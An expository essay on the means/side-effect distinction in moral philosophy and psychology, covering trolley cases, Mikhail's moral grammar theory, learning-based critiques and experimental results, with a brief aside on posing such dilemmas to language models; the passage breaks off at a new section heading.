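# Harm as a Means and Harm as a Side Effect in Human and Language Model Moral Judgment

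## The cases, the principle and what the experiments measure

Many people judge it worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. A harm is a means when it helps bring about the good end and the plan would fail without it. A side effect is a result that the agent foresees but neither aims at nor needs. Theologians and philosophers have argued about this difference since the Middle Ages, and psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1990s. Psychologists have also found that people more readily call a side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good. Researchers now ask language models the same questions and study whether their answers are related to how they act.

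Two stories about a runaway trolley dominate the discussion. In Switch, the trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track, and someone can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead. In Footbridge, someone can save the five by pushing a large man off a bridge over the track so that his body stops the trolley. Cushman (2013) summarises surveys in which a great majority of people accept the sacrifice in Switch but only a small minority accept it in Footbridge. Acting kills one person and saves five in both stories, so the number of deaths alone cannot explain the difference.

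### Where the cases come from

The trolley problem comes from an essay on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, by the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967). The essay compares two cases. In one, the driver of a runaway tram is heading towards five men working on the track and can only steer onto another track, where one man is working. In the other, rioters hold five hostages, and a judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most of us would tell the driver to steer towards the one man, but would be appalled at the judge. The difference Foot saw is that the judge needs the innocent man to die, while the driver doesn't need the man on the track to die. If the man on the track managed to escape, the driver would not go after him and kill him, but if the hanging failed, the judge would have to have the innocent man killed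 some other way.

Foot did not think this explained the verdicts. On her account, the driver has to choose between injuring five people and injuring one, and should do the lesser injury. The judge would be injuring one person to aid others, and the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to aid. Her best evidence was a hospital case in which doctors can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient whom they cannot move. That patient's death would be purely a side effect, yet it still seems wrong to make the gas.

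The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, then gave the choice to a bystander instead of the driver. A driver who does nothing kills the five people, whereas a bystander who does nothing lets them die. If Foot is right, the bystander is therefore in the same position as the judge and should not throw the switch. Thomson felt that the bystander may throw it. She proposed that people may redirect an existing threat from many onto few, provided that the steps they take to redirect it do not infringe a serious right of the person who dies. Toppling a man off a bridge infringes such a right, but turning a trolley does not. She added a version of Footbridge in which the agent makes the man fall by wobbling the handrail he is leaning on, without touching him, and she thought this just as impermissible as pushing him.

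Thomson later changed her mind about Switch. By 2008 she held that it is wrong for the bystander to turn the trolley, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. Philosophers still disagree about Switch, though experimenters usually treat it as the easy case.

### Two pairs, one of them cleaner

Switch and Footbridge share the numbers, the runaway trolley and the choice between acting and standing by, but they differ in several other ways. The one death is a side effect in Switch and a means in Footbridge. Footbridge also involves personal contact, since the agent pushes the victim. According to Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, the person at the switch redirects an existing threat, while the person on the bridge introduces a new one. Thomson would disagree, since she counts the push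 as a way of making the same trolley threaten someone else. With so many differences, we cannot tell from a gap between the verdicts, however wide, which difference produced it.

Loop and Man-in-Front remove most of these confounds. In Loop, which Thomson invented, the side track rejoins the main line, so a diverted trolley would come back towards the five if the one man on the side track were not heavy enough to stop it. In Man-in-Front, a boulder on the track behind him would stop the trolley on its own. In both cases, the agent diverts the same kind of threat by throwing a switch, without touching anyone, and one man dies while five live. The only intended difference is that the man's body stops the trolley in Loop and the boulder stops it in Man-in-Front.

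In Hauser and colleagues' wording, the two stories match closely but not perfectly. The Loop story first mentions "a heavy object" on the side track and then reveals that the object is a man, while in Man-in-Front the object and the man are separate from the start. The driver also faints in one story and not in the other. These differences are small, but the effect that the pair is supposed to isolate may be small too.

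### The doctrine of double effect and the means principle

The obvious candidate for explaining the trolley verdicts is much older than trolleys. The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if the death is "beside the intention" and the force is no more than the defence requires. Later Catholic writers turned this into a rule for any act with one good and one bad effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard version with four conditions, all of which the act has to meet:

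1. The act, taken by itself, is good or at least morally neutral. Turning a trolley onto another track passes.
2. The agent does not will the bad effect and only puts up with it. An agent who could get the good result without the harm should do so.
3. The good effect comes from the act itself and not by way of the bad effect. Footbridge fails here, because the rescue runs through what happens to the man.
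4. The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one. Saving five lives at the cost of one is the usual example of a trade that passes, and saving a rare flower at that cost would not.

Under the fourth condition, a harm can be wrong even if nobody intended it, contrary to a common misreading of the doctrine. Foot gives the example of merchants who sell cooking oil they know is poisonous and unemployed gravediggers who sell the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers need anyone to die, but both groups are murderers. A defender of the doctrine can agree, because earning a living does not justify killing people, whether as a means or as a side effect.

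Experiments usually test only the part of the doctrine that the third condition contributes. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) calls this part the means principle. It holds that, all else being equal, causing a bad outcome as a means to a worthy goal is morally worse, or harder to justify, than causing the same outcome as a side effect. This is a weaker claim than the traditional doctrine, which in its Catholic versions absolutely forbids killing an innocent person as a means. Someone who accepts only the means principle could hold that pushing the man is wrong to save five people but right to save five thousand, as long as pushing him requires a stronger justification than turning a switch.

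The principle also applies when nobody dies. Feltz and May describe a bleach spill spreading towards five rare books. Many people would accept diverting the spill, even if it then ruins one other book. Many of them find it less acceptable to block the spill with somebody else's beloved book, although this also sacrifices one book to save five.

### A simple test for telling means from side effects

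A harm is a side effect if the agent's plan would still work without it, and a means if the plan would fail. In Thomson's version of this test, which is easy to apply, we ask whether the agent could still have saved the five if the one person had vanished just before the agent began.

| Case | What keeps the trolley from the five | Could the agent save them if the man vanished? | The harm is | Personal contact |
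|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The side track | Yes | A side effect | No |
| Footbridge | The man's body | No | A means | Yes |
| Loop | The man's body | No | A means | No |
| Man-in-Front | The boulder | Yes | A side effect | No |

The two versions of the test can give different answers, because making the man vanish removes more than the harm to him. Suppose that the man in Footbridge stops the trolley and, by a miracle, gets up unhurt. The five are still safe, so strictly the plan needed his body on the track but not his death, and a defender could call the death a side effect. Foot mocked this argument with a story about cave explorers who dynamite a fat man blocking the exit and then plead that they never wanted to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". She thought that defenders of double effect would rightly reject the plea but would have considerable difficulty saying where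 the line falls. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear solution. Hauser and colleagues describe the harm in Loop as battery, which gives a workable rule for trolley cases. If the trolley's striking the man counts as the harm, both versions of the test agree on all four cases. Plans in the real world are often messier, and the more formal definitions of intention are useful there.

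The test sorts harms into means and side effects, but it does not settle which acts are permissible. It classes the death in Foot's hospital gas case as a side effect, yet the act still seems wrong. It classes the death in Loop as a means, but Thomson argued that the agent may turn the trolley anyway, since an extra stretch of track can hardly make a major moral difference. She built Loop to challenge the idea that a surgeon who cuts up a healthy visitor to supply five patients with organs acts wrongly, while the bystander does not, because the surgeon uses his victim. The agent in Loop also uses his victim, on any plausible account of "using" that covers the surgeon. Thomson concluded that if Loop is permissible, being used cannot be what distinguishes the surgeon's case from the bystander's.

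### Permissible, intentional, blameworthy

Researchers ask at least three questions about these stories: whether the act is morally allowed (a permissibility judgment), whether the agent brought about the harm intentionally, and how much blame or punishment the agent deserves. A change to the story that affects one answer may not affect the others.

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, compared the first and the last of these. Judgments of wrongness or permissibility depended mainly on what the agent wanted and believed would happen. Judgments of blame and punishment depended both on that and on whether the agent caused harm. If two people each throw a brick at a neighbour and one misses, their acts look about equally wrong, but most of us would punish the one who hit. Feltz and May therefore left studies of blame out of their pooled analysis and kept those about what a person should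 do, whether the wording was "wrong", "acceptable", "appropriate" or "which would you choose?".

Outside morality, the question about intention is often a plain question of fact, and Cushman and Young (2011) point out that people attribute causes and intentions in all sorts of nonmoral settings. But the outcome of an act can also shape what people conclude about the agent's mind, which Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe as a "backwards inference". This is awkward for the doctrine of double effect. If people call a death a side effect partly because they already approve of the act, the label cannot be the neutral fact that explains their approval. "Intentional" also differs in meaning from "means". A reader may say that the person at the switch killed the one man intentionally, knowing that he would die, and still see that the plan did not need his death.

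### How the studies measure a difference

Nearly all the evidence comes from vignettes, short written cases in which researchers change one feature and compare the answers. In a between-subject design, each person judges one case and the researchers compare groups. In a within-subject design, each person judges both cases. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) used a within-subject design in which each participant worked through 32 scenarios in varied order. This removes much of the noise that comes from some people being stricter than others, but an earlier answer can influence a later one, and a participant who sees the cases together may work out what the study is about. Hauser and colleagues gave each person four scenarios but compared verdicts using only each person's first answer, which made the comparison between-subject.

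A difference can be real and still tiny, so researchers also report an effect size. Suppose 80 of 100 people call the act permissible in a side-effect case, and 60 of another 100 call it permissible in the matching means case. The odds of calling it permissible are 80 to 20, or 4, in the first group and 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the second. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives an odds ratio of about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Papers often report the natural logarithm of the ratio instead, which is about 0.98 here and would be 0 if there were no difference. The odds are about 2.7 times as high in the side-effect case, but the number of people who call the act permissible is only a third higher.

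Now suppose the same people had rated the act from 1 to 7, averaging 5.2 for the side-effect case and 4.6 for the means case, with ratings in each group typically spread about 1.5 points around the average (the standard deviation). The standardized difference is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, or 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. Psychologists often call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.4 the groups overlap heavily. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the side-effect case gives a higher rating than a random reader of the means case only about 61% of the time. Within-subject studies have a similar measure, the standardized mean change, which is based on each person's shift in rating between the two cases.

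Most of these methods also work on language models, but the results may depend on whether the model is a base model or a fine-tuned one. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers that engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A model with only that training is a base model. Given the Footbridge story and a question, it may answer or it may write another exam question, since both are likely continuations. Researchers can still get a verdict by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". A fine-tuned model has been trained further, on examples of good replies and on people's preferences between rival replies, to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. Public chatbots are fine-tuned models whose developers have shaped how they respond to talk of killing, so they may refuse or hedge where a base model would continue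 the text. A pattern such as favouring Man-in-Front over Loop probably came from the human-written training text if the base model already shows it, and more likely from the later training if only the fine-tuned version does.

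## The theory that people have an unconscious moral grammar

Hauser, Cushman and their co-authors found in 2007 that many people who accept the sacrifice in Switch and reject it in Footbridge cannot say what makes the difference. Similarly, anyone who grew up speaking English can hear that "the red big bus" is wrong, but few could state the rule. John Mikhail, a legal scholar and cognitive scientist at Georgetown University, thinks moral judgment and language work in similar ways. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), Mikhail proposed that people turn a story into a structured description of acts, causes and goals, and then apply rules to that description. On this theory, they are aware of the verdict but not of the steps that led to it.

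### The analogy with language

In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (2008), Hauser, Young and Cushman describe what linguists call a grammar as the rules or operations with which any normally developing person unconsciously produces and understands a limitless range of sentences. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that part of this system must be innate, because children acquire it without lessons and what they hear is too patchy to build it from alone. The philosopher John Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that describing our sense of justice may be like describing a native speaker's sense of what is grammatical. Hauser and his co-authors trace the spirit of this idea to Adam Smith in 1759, but they take its logic from Chomsky.

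Mikhail turned Rawls's remark into a research programme. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) was an early statement of it, and Mikhail's book *Elements of Moral Cognition* followed in 2011. According to Phelan's review, Mikhail uses the first part of the book to set out Chomsky's theory and its moral counterparts, and to argue that Rawls was well aware of the parallel.

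Mikhail makes two claims that need different arguments. The first is that people have a moral grammar. They can judge endlessly many cases they have never met, so they cannot be looking up stored verdicts. They must have general rules and a way of analysing a new case so that the rules apply to it. The second claim is that part of this grammar is innate, which someone could reject while accepting the first.

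Mikhail also borrows Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a person tacitly knows, and performance, how the person uses that knowledge on a given occasion. A tired speaker may garble sentences but still know English grammar. Similarly, a distracted participant may give a verdict that does not match their moral grammar.

Marc Hauser, then a psychologist at Harvard, popularised a version that leaves more room for culture. Hauser (2008) argued that biology supplies a limited set of possible moral systems and that each culture selects among them, just as it selects Korean or French from the possible languages. Chomsky's followers describe this with "parameters", which work like switches that a child's surroundings set one way or the other. On Hauser's account, one society may set a parameter to permit a certain kind of killing, and another to forbid it. He also held that emotions come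 after moral judgments and do not produce them. Later descriptions of the theory often reduce it to three principles, as *Early ethics* (2026) does: harm by action is worse than harm by omission, harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it, and harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. Mikhail's own rules come from law and are more detailed.

### How the computation works for Switch and Footbridge

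A trolley story is only a few sentences long, does not mention battery, and usually leaves out what the agent wants. In the 2011 book, Mikhail describes several kinds of structure that a reader has to supply before any rule can apply. The reader puts the events in chronological order and works out which event causes which. The reader then judges effects as good or bad, counting a death as bad and preventing one as good. The reader also decides which effects the agent was aiming at, and places some events in legal categories such as battery and homicide.

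The result is an "act tree" whose trunk runs from the agent's first physical act up to the agent's goal, with each step happening by way of the one below it. The steps between the first act and the goal are means. Effects that the agent foresees but does not need are side branches.

In Switch, the agent throws the switch to turn the trolley, and turns the trolley to keep it from killing the five. Saving the five is the agent's end, so the trunk of the tree stops there. A side branch from the turning of the trolley shows the trolley hitting and killing the man on the side track.

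In Footbridge, the agent stops the trolley by making it hit the man, and makes it hit him by pushing him into its path. The blow to the man is now part of the trunk. His death can still go on a side branch, because the impact of his body, not his death, stops the trolley.

| Part of the tree | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| First act | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man (battery) |
| Means | Turning the trolley | Putting him in its path; the trolley hits him (battery) |
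| End | The five are not killed | The five are not killed |
| Side effects | The trolley hits the man (battery); he dies (homicide) | He dies (homicide) |
| Does the plan run through a battery? | No | Yes |

Battery here means, roughly as in law, harmful or offensive contact with another person's body without consent. An agent can commit it knowingly without aiming to, so the agents in both stories commit battery and homicide. If the prohibitions on battery and homicide were the only rules, both acts would be wrong.

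The double-effect rule distinguishes Switch from Footbridge. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, quotes the rule from Mikhail's book. It is an exception to the prohibitions of battery and homicide. It closely follows the traditional doctrine, but also requires that the agent not directly intend the prohibited act. The exception applies to Switch because the battery and the homicide are both side effects. It does not apply to Footbridge, where the agent commits battery in order to save the five, so the prohibition of battery stands.

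The theory doesn't require a push, though a push makes the battery easier to see. In Loop, nobody touches the man, but the plan still requires the trolley to hit him. Mikhail's rules therefore forbid Loop and permit Man-in-Front. Treating the blow itself as the wrong also avoids the problem of closeness, since the plan requires the blow even if the man survives it.

Fitzpatrick objects that Mikhail gives no general procedure for deciding what an agent intends and simply stipulates it for each story. On a natural definition, adapted from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an agent intends only the expected consequences that explain why the agent acted. If people use that definition, the problem of closeness returns, and a double-effect rule about harm would permit the push in Footbridge. Fitzpatrick prefers a rule from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Under this rule, what matters is whether the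 agent deliberately involves the victim in order to get something out of that involvement, whether or not the agent intends the harm. Fitzpatrick argues that this version fits the data best. Mikhail could adopt it while keeping the trees.

### Testing the trees

Researchers have directly tested one step of the computation, in which people infer what the agent intended. In Switch, the agent may want to save the five and regret the one death, or may want the one man dead and not care about the five. The chain of causes is the same either way. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent*, proposed that people resolve this ambiguity with a "good intention prior", assuming that the agent was aiming at the good effect unless they learn otherwise.

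Levine and colleagues gave adults three versions of the Switch story. One did not state the agent's intention, one described an agent who wanted to save the five, and one described an agent who wanted to kill the one. When the intention was not stated, 59 of 60 people answered that the agent threw the switch to save the five, and 72% called the act permissible. The figures were nearly the same when the good intention was stated, at 53 of 54 and 78%. The researchers then swapped the numbers, so that the agent saved one person and killed five. Without a stated intention, 54 of 57 people still thought the agent was trying to save the one, but only 30% called the act permissible. That fits the condition that the good must outweigh the bad, although simply counting lives would give the same verdict. Preschoolers who heard a similar story about a squirrel and some cookies made the same assumption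 about intention, but less strongly.

This is good evidence for the assumption, though participants could choose only between saving and killing. The result for the malicious agent is harder to reconcile with the double-effect rule. When the story said that the agent wanted to kill the one man, 27 of 55 people still called throwing the switch permissible. Some of them may not have believed the story, since 18 of the 55 insisted that the agent was trying to save the five. But even if all 18 called the act permissible, at least nine people thought that the agent was trying to kill the man and still called it permissible. Perhaps they were judging what anyone at the switch may do rather than this agent's reasons for doing it, but Mikhail's rule, as written, does not allow for that.

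A second kind of test uses ordinary English to find out which tree people have in mind. If an event is part of the trunk, people should accept that the agent reached the goal "by" bringing it about, or brought it about "in order to" reach the goal. "She saved the five by putting the man in front of the trolley" sounds right for Footbridge, and no such sentence should sound right for the man in Switch. *The Mental Representation of Human Action* (Levine, Leslie and Mikhail, 2018) reports six studies with probes like these. The first supported the trees for two classic dilemmas, but some answers surprised the researchers, who used the next three studies to look for explanations.

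Even if people have such trees, the trees may not produce their verdicts. Watkins and Laham (2016), in *An investigation of the use of linguistic probes*, tested whether answers to "by" and "in order to" questions were related to moral judgments in the way the theory predicts, and found that they were not. Watkins and Laham concluded that the procedure needs revision but still thought the analogy theoretically rich. That is fair, since "by" may be an imprecise way to detect an unconscious representation. Still, the link from tree to verdict is central to the theory, and this attempt to observe it failed.

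### Could children learn the rules?

All of this could also be true of rules that people learn from their parents. Mikhail's case for innateness is the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus, which he models on Chomsky's argument about language. A child may hear her parents say "don't hit your sister" and see them scold her brother for pushing. These events fit a rule against harming people, but also rules against touching them roughly, letting them come to harm, or using harm as a means. The parents are unlikely to explain which rule they mean, and they couldn't if the rule is unconscious. If children still end up with the same subtle rule, something innate must have helped them learn it.

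The philosopher Chandra Sripada objected that children do not have to learn anything so elaborate. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), Mikhail replied that Sripada had mistaken what children learn for a list of simple commands such as "share your toys". He argued that even young children's judgments are considerably more complex than that and seem to follow something more like a legal code.

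A more serious challenge is that the rules are subtle but the evidence is rich enough to learn them from. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), start from the "size principle", which psychologists also use to explain how children learn words. Suppose a friend rolls a die three times out of sight and calls out 4, 2 and 5. You know only that the die has either six sides or twenty. Either die could produce these numbers, but the probability is (1/6)³, or 1 in 216, for the six-sided die and (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000, for the twenty-sided one. The evidence therefore favours the six-sided die by about 37 to 1. In general, if *n* examples all fit a hypothesis that covers *N* equally likely possibilities, their probability under it is (1/*N*)ⁿ, so each additional example that fits two hypotheses strengthens the case for the narrower one.

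Suppose a child is trying to work out whether a rule about litter means "do not drop litter" or "do not leave litter lying around". The first rule is act-based, meaning it forbids bringing about a result but not allowing it. The second is wider and also forbids walking past somebody else's wrapper. If dropping litter makes up half of all the ways to break the wider rule, each case of dropping that the child hears about is twice as likely under the narrow rule. After five offences, all of them cases of dropping, the odds favor the narrow rule by 32 to 1. The child can therefore learn that walking past is allowed without being told. This assumes that the child hears about a fair sample of offences, but it requires no innate moral rule.

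People seem to need fewer examples than this. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) points out that in earlier experiments a single violation was enough for participants to infer that a rule was act-based. An innate bias would explain this, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have instead learned an "overhypothesis" that most rules are act-based, so a new one probably is too. Similarly, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found that each holds only one colour can guess the colour of the next bag after drawing one marble. If they are right, people who grow up with many rules that are not act-based, or are taught them in a laboratory, should come to expect new rules of that kind. In *Rational Rules*, Nichols extends the approach to a principle that Mikhail includes in the moral grammar, that whatever the rules do not forbid is permitted.

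As it stands, this does not fully explain the trolley pattern. The agent at the switch and the agent on the bridge both cause a death by acting, so an act-based rule against killing forbids both actions. If nearly all the harms that adults scold children for are ones somebody was aiming at, the size principle could favor a rule against aiming at harm over a rule against knowingly causing it, because the first fits the examples more tightly. The learner would still need the idea that a large enough benefit can justify harm as a side effect.

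The learner must also be able to tell "causing" from "allowing", and "aiming at" from "foreseeing", before weighing one against the other. Mikhail could take this ability as the innate part, but people draw the same distinctions when nothing moral is at stake, so it might be innate without being specifically moral. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* treats this question of domain specificity as central to the dispute between nativists and their opponents. The poverty argument gives reasonable support to the claim that children start with something innate, but much weaker support to the claim that they start with a double-effect rule.

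### Is the analogy any good?

In 2007, Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob, two of the theory's best-known critics, asked whether a separate mental module produces moral judgments, whether moral judgment has a grammatical structure of its own, and whether moral diversity comes from parameters that cultures set. They concluded that concepts from formal grammar are of limited value for studying moral judgment.

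The most serious objection to the theory is that the hierarchy in act trees may belong to how we understand action generally, not to morality in particular. A plan to bake a cake also has a hierarchy, in which cracking the eggs is a means, the cake is the end and the dirty bowl is a side effect. Cushman and Young make a related point about the rules: a principle can describe someone's judgments correctly even if that person didn't reason from it. Cushman (2014) observes in *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect* that most psychological theories treat the double-effect pattern as an accidental by-product of how the mind works. These include Cushman's own theory, which explains the pattern by the values people attach to actions and outcomes.

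On the third question, Rex and Abrantes, in *Moral Nativism* (2017), found little evidence that moral judgments follow the model of principles and parameters. This counts against Hauser's version more than Mikhail's, because Hauser relies on cultures choosing from a fixed set of options. Rex and Abrantes still thought that the ease with which people learn moral rules suggests a brain that is somehow prepared for them. Martin, in *Against the Linguistic Analogy* (2012), goes further, arguing that either we lack the innate rules and concepts that the model ascribes to us or it is the wrong model of moral cognition.

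Mikhail claims less than the word "grammar" may suggest. In the 2007 article, he calls the evidence neither univocal nor conclusive, but says it gives at least modest support for a faculty that is like the language faculty "in some respects". He also places the theory at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the problem the mind has to solve and leaves open how the brain solves it. So a critic who finds no moral module in the brain has not thereby refuted his tree diagrams of actions. Mallon, a critic, similarly concedes in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out* that even a weak analogy can be an important guide to research.

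The psychologist Joshua Greene explained the aversion to Footbridge partly by an emotional response to "personal" harm. Mikhail replies that people must have some description of an event before they can be upset by it. In *Any Animal Whatever*, he analyzed Greene's dilemmas in legal terms. All of the personal dilemmas described serious wrongs involving bodily injury, but only five of the 19 "impersonal" ones were comparable. Any difference Greene found between the two groups could therefore be due to the difference between battery and other acts. This shows that Greene's groups were badly matched, but it does not show that people use an unconscious law of battery to classify the cases.

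### Evidence that would support or undermine the theory

The most direct support for the theory would come from differences between people. If the tree produces the verdict, people who interpret the same story differently should judge it differently. In Switch, the people who condemn the act should be those who take the man's death to be part of the plan. Changing a detail so that the harm moves from a side branch to the trunk should also change the verdict, even when people do not notice why. If verdicts change while the trees stay the same, something other than the tree is producing them.

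On Mikhail's account, people work out what someone intended before they judge the act, so it would count against the account if they inferred the intention from their verdict. Fitzpatrick replies that intention and verdict can each influence the other, and that what people say about intention may differ from the unconscious representation that the rules use. Both replies could be right, but the second makes the theory harder to test, because it is unclear which answers would contradict it.

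The distinction between competence and performance would also make the theory irrefutable if defenders called every awkward answer a performance error. In Levine and colleagues' study, 28% of those who read the silent version of Switch called the act impermissible. It is hard to imagine 28% of English speakers rejecting a simple, well-formed sentence. Fitzpatrick thinks such minorities are normal in psychology and no great threat to the theory, which is reasonable so long as defenders can predict who will disagree and why.

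The best evidence that the double-effect rule is innate would be children applying it before they could have encountered examples that favour it. The learning account predicts that children's rules will follow the examples they hear, so children should be slower to excuse harmful side effects in communities that blame people heavily for them.

Comparing Loop with Man-in-Front is a simpler test of the rules themselves. Mikhail's rules forbid the action in Loop and permit it in Man-in-Front, so people should judge them clearly differently if the theory is right. If people judge the two cases nearly alike, the double-effect rule may be part of moral thinking, but it cannot be the main reason Footbridge seems so much worse than Switch.

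## Controlled experiments with matched trolley cases

In a large experiment, people judged Loop somewhat more harshly than Man-in-Front, as Mikhail's rules predict, but most still considered Loop permissible. Several later experiments found no difference between the two cases. Other features of the stories also affect people's judgments, especially whether the agent pushes the victim, and psychologists have tried to separate their effects by varying one feature at a time.

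### Three principles and the reasons people give

In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested three principles, which concern action, physical contact and harm as a means. They wrote 18 matched pairs of stories, six for each principle. Later writers often reduce the moral grammar theory to these three principles.

Four of the stories involve a runaway boxcar. Frank pushes a man off a footbridge into its path to slow it down. Evan does the same by pulling a lever that drops the man. Jeff could pull a lever to keep the man from falling, but leaves it alone so that the boxcar will hit him. Dennis pulls a lever that turns the boxcar onto a side track, and the lever also happens to drop a man in front of it there. Comparing Evan with Frank tests the effect of contact, and comparing him with Jeff tests the effect of action. Comparing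 him with Dennis tests the means principle, because both pull a lever that drops a man in front of the boxcar, but only Evan needs the boxcar to hit him.

The analysis covers 332 visitors to a Harvard website called the Moral Sense Test. They were 37 years old on average, most came from the United States, Canada or Britain, and a quarter had studied some moral philosophy. They rated each act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The average ratings differed significantly in the direction that the principle predicts in 17 of the 18 pairs, the exception being a contact pair.

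The differences for the means principle were mostly small. They ranged from 0.24 to 0.50 points on the seven-point scale in five of the six pairs, and reached 1.12 in the sixth. The average difference across each principle's six pairs was about 0.89 points for action, 0.47 for contact and 0.46 for means.

The researchers then showed people pairs of stories they had judged differently, in the way one of the principles predicts, and asked them to explain why. To count as sufficient, an explanation only had to mention a factual difference between the stories that could account for the person's answers. The table shows the results for the 526 usable explanations. The categories overlap, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

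| What people did when asked to explain | Action | Contact | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient explanation | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Said they were unsure how to justify their answers | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied that there was a moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Gave a reason that did not fit their own answers | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Added facts to the story or said they had made a mistake | 10% | 32% | 29% |

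Someone who consciously reasons from a principle should be able to state it, but about two thirds of the explanations for the pairs that tested the means principle failed to do so, even by a lenient standard. Researchers therefore cannot find out whether people use this principle just by asking for their reasons, and have to infer it from how people judge matched cases. The result also fits Mikhail's claim that people apply rules they are unaware of. But most people could explain the pairs that tested action. Cushman and colleagues concluded that several systems produce moral judgments, whereas Mikhail had proposed a single one.

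Many of these people may have had no principle to state. Someone who arbitrarily gives one story a 4 and its partner a 3 will also struggle to explain the difference. The average differences were small, and the researchers asked only about answers that fit a principle, so some of those answers may have fit by chance. But people explained the contact pairs nearly twice as often, even though the average difference for those pairs was about the same size. The explanations also differed by principle after the researchers allowed for the size of the difference in each pair. Random answers therefore probably account for some of the failures to explain, but not for most of the contrast between principles.

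Participants could often name physical contact as the reason for their answers, but some then rejected it as a reason. One admitted being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". Hardly anyone rejected the action principle in this way.

### A wide gap and a narrow one

Hauser and colleagues analyzed answers from about 5,000 visitors to the same website between September 2003 and January 2004. When only each person's first answer is counted, 89% said that the agent may turn the train in Switch, and 11% said that the agent may shove the man in Footbridge. In the second pair, 72% allowed the action in Man-in-Front and 56% allowed it in Loop. The gap is 78 percentage points in the first pair (an odds ratio of about 65) and 16 in the second (an odds ratio of about 2).

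The table lists the main differences between Switch and Footbridge, any of which could contribute to the wide gap. It also shows which of them remain in Hauser and colleagues' versions of Loop and Man-in-Front. "Personal force" means that the agent's own muscles move the victim, whether with bare hands or a pole.

| Feature | Switch | Footbridge | Does it differ between Loop and Man-in-Front? |
|---|---|---|---|
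| Role of the one man's death | Side effect | Means | Yes |
| Personal contact | No | Yes | No |
| Personal force | No | Yes | No |
| What the agent moves | The train | The man | No |
| Distance between agent and victim | Not close | Side by side | No |
| Danger to the man | An existing threat, redirected | Arguably a new threat | No |
| Story presents the man as a heavy weight | No | Yes | Yes |
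| Rescue depends on a body stopping a train | No | Yes | Yes |

More than half of the participants allowed the action in Loop, although it also uses the man as a means. Even if the means principle explains the whole 16-point gap, most of the 78-point gap must come from something else, or from the means principle combined with something else.

The last two rows of the table also leave some doubt about the 16 points. Some people may reject Loop because they don't believe a man can stop a train, and others may react to its "heavy object" wording.

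Within a single session, only 5.8% of people gave different verdicts on Loop and Man-in-Front. Hauser and colleagues think people answered alike because the stories look so similar. That is plausible, but someone who cares whether the agent needs the man's death should notice the difference more easily with both stories fresh in mind. The yes-or-no question may partly explain the matching verdicts. Cushman and colleagues did find differences within the same people, but they used a seven-point scale, which could register a half-point shift too small to turn a yes into a no.

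To find more people who judged the two stories differently, Hauser and colleagues wrote to visitors who had seen only one of them and asked about the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 (33%) allowed Man-in-Front and rejected Loop. This share overstates how common the pattern is, because the researchers had contacted only people whose first answer fitted it. Twenty-three of the 68 gave usable explanations, and three of those 23 identified a relevant difference between the stories. For Switch and Footbridge, 30% of 330 people identified one, even though that pair offers many more differences to mention.

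Other researchers have asked the yes-or-no question about Loop and Man-in-Front, with mixed results. Feltz and May list four sets of figures:

| Study | Loop permissible | Man-in-Front permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Mikhail (2002/2011) | 48% | 62% |
| Hauser and colleagues (2007) | 56% | 72% |
| Zimmerman (2013) | 89% | 89% |
| May (unpublished) | 77% | 77% |

Acceptance of Loop ranges from 48% to 89% across these studies, and that spread is much larger than any gap between Loop and Man-in-Front. Acceptance apparently depends more on who took part and how the researchers told the story than on whether the man is used as a means.

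The two studies without a gap do not rule out an effect. May's was small, and Feltz and May calculate a 95% confidence interval of −0.95 to 0.95 for its log odds ratio. This is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. Hauser and colleagues' result is 0.70 on this scale, well inside the interval. Zimmerman also collected ratings, which are more informative. They gave a standardized difference of 0, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.28. Hauser and colleagues' gap is about 0.4 on this measure, so Zimmerman's ratings are consistent with a small effect but hard to reconcile with one that large. When Feltz and May pooled 101 studies, they found a small effect that remained in cases without personal contact.

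### Pushing the victim

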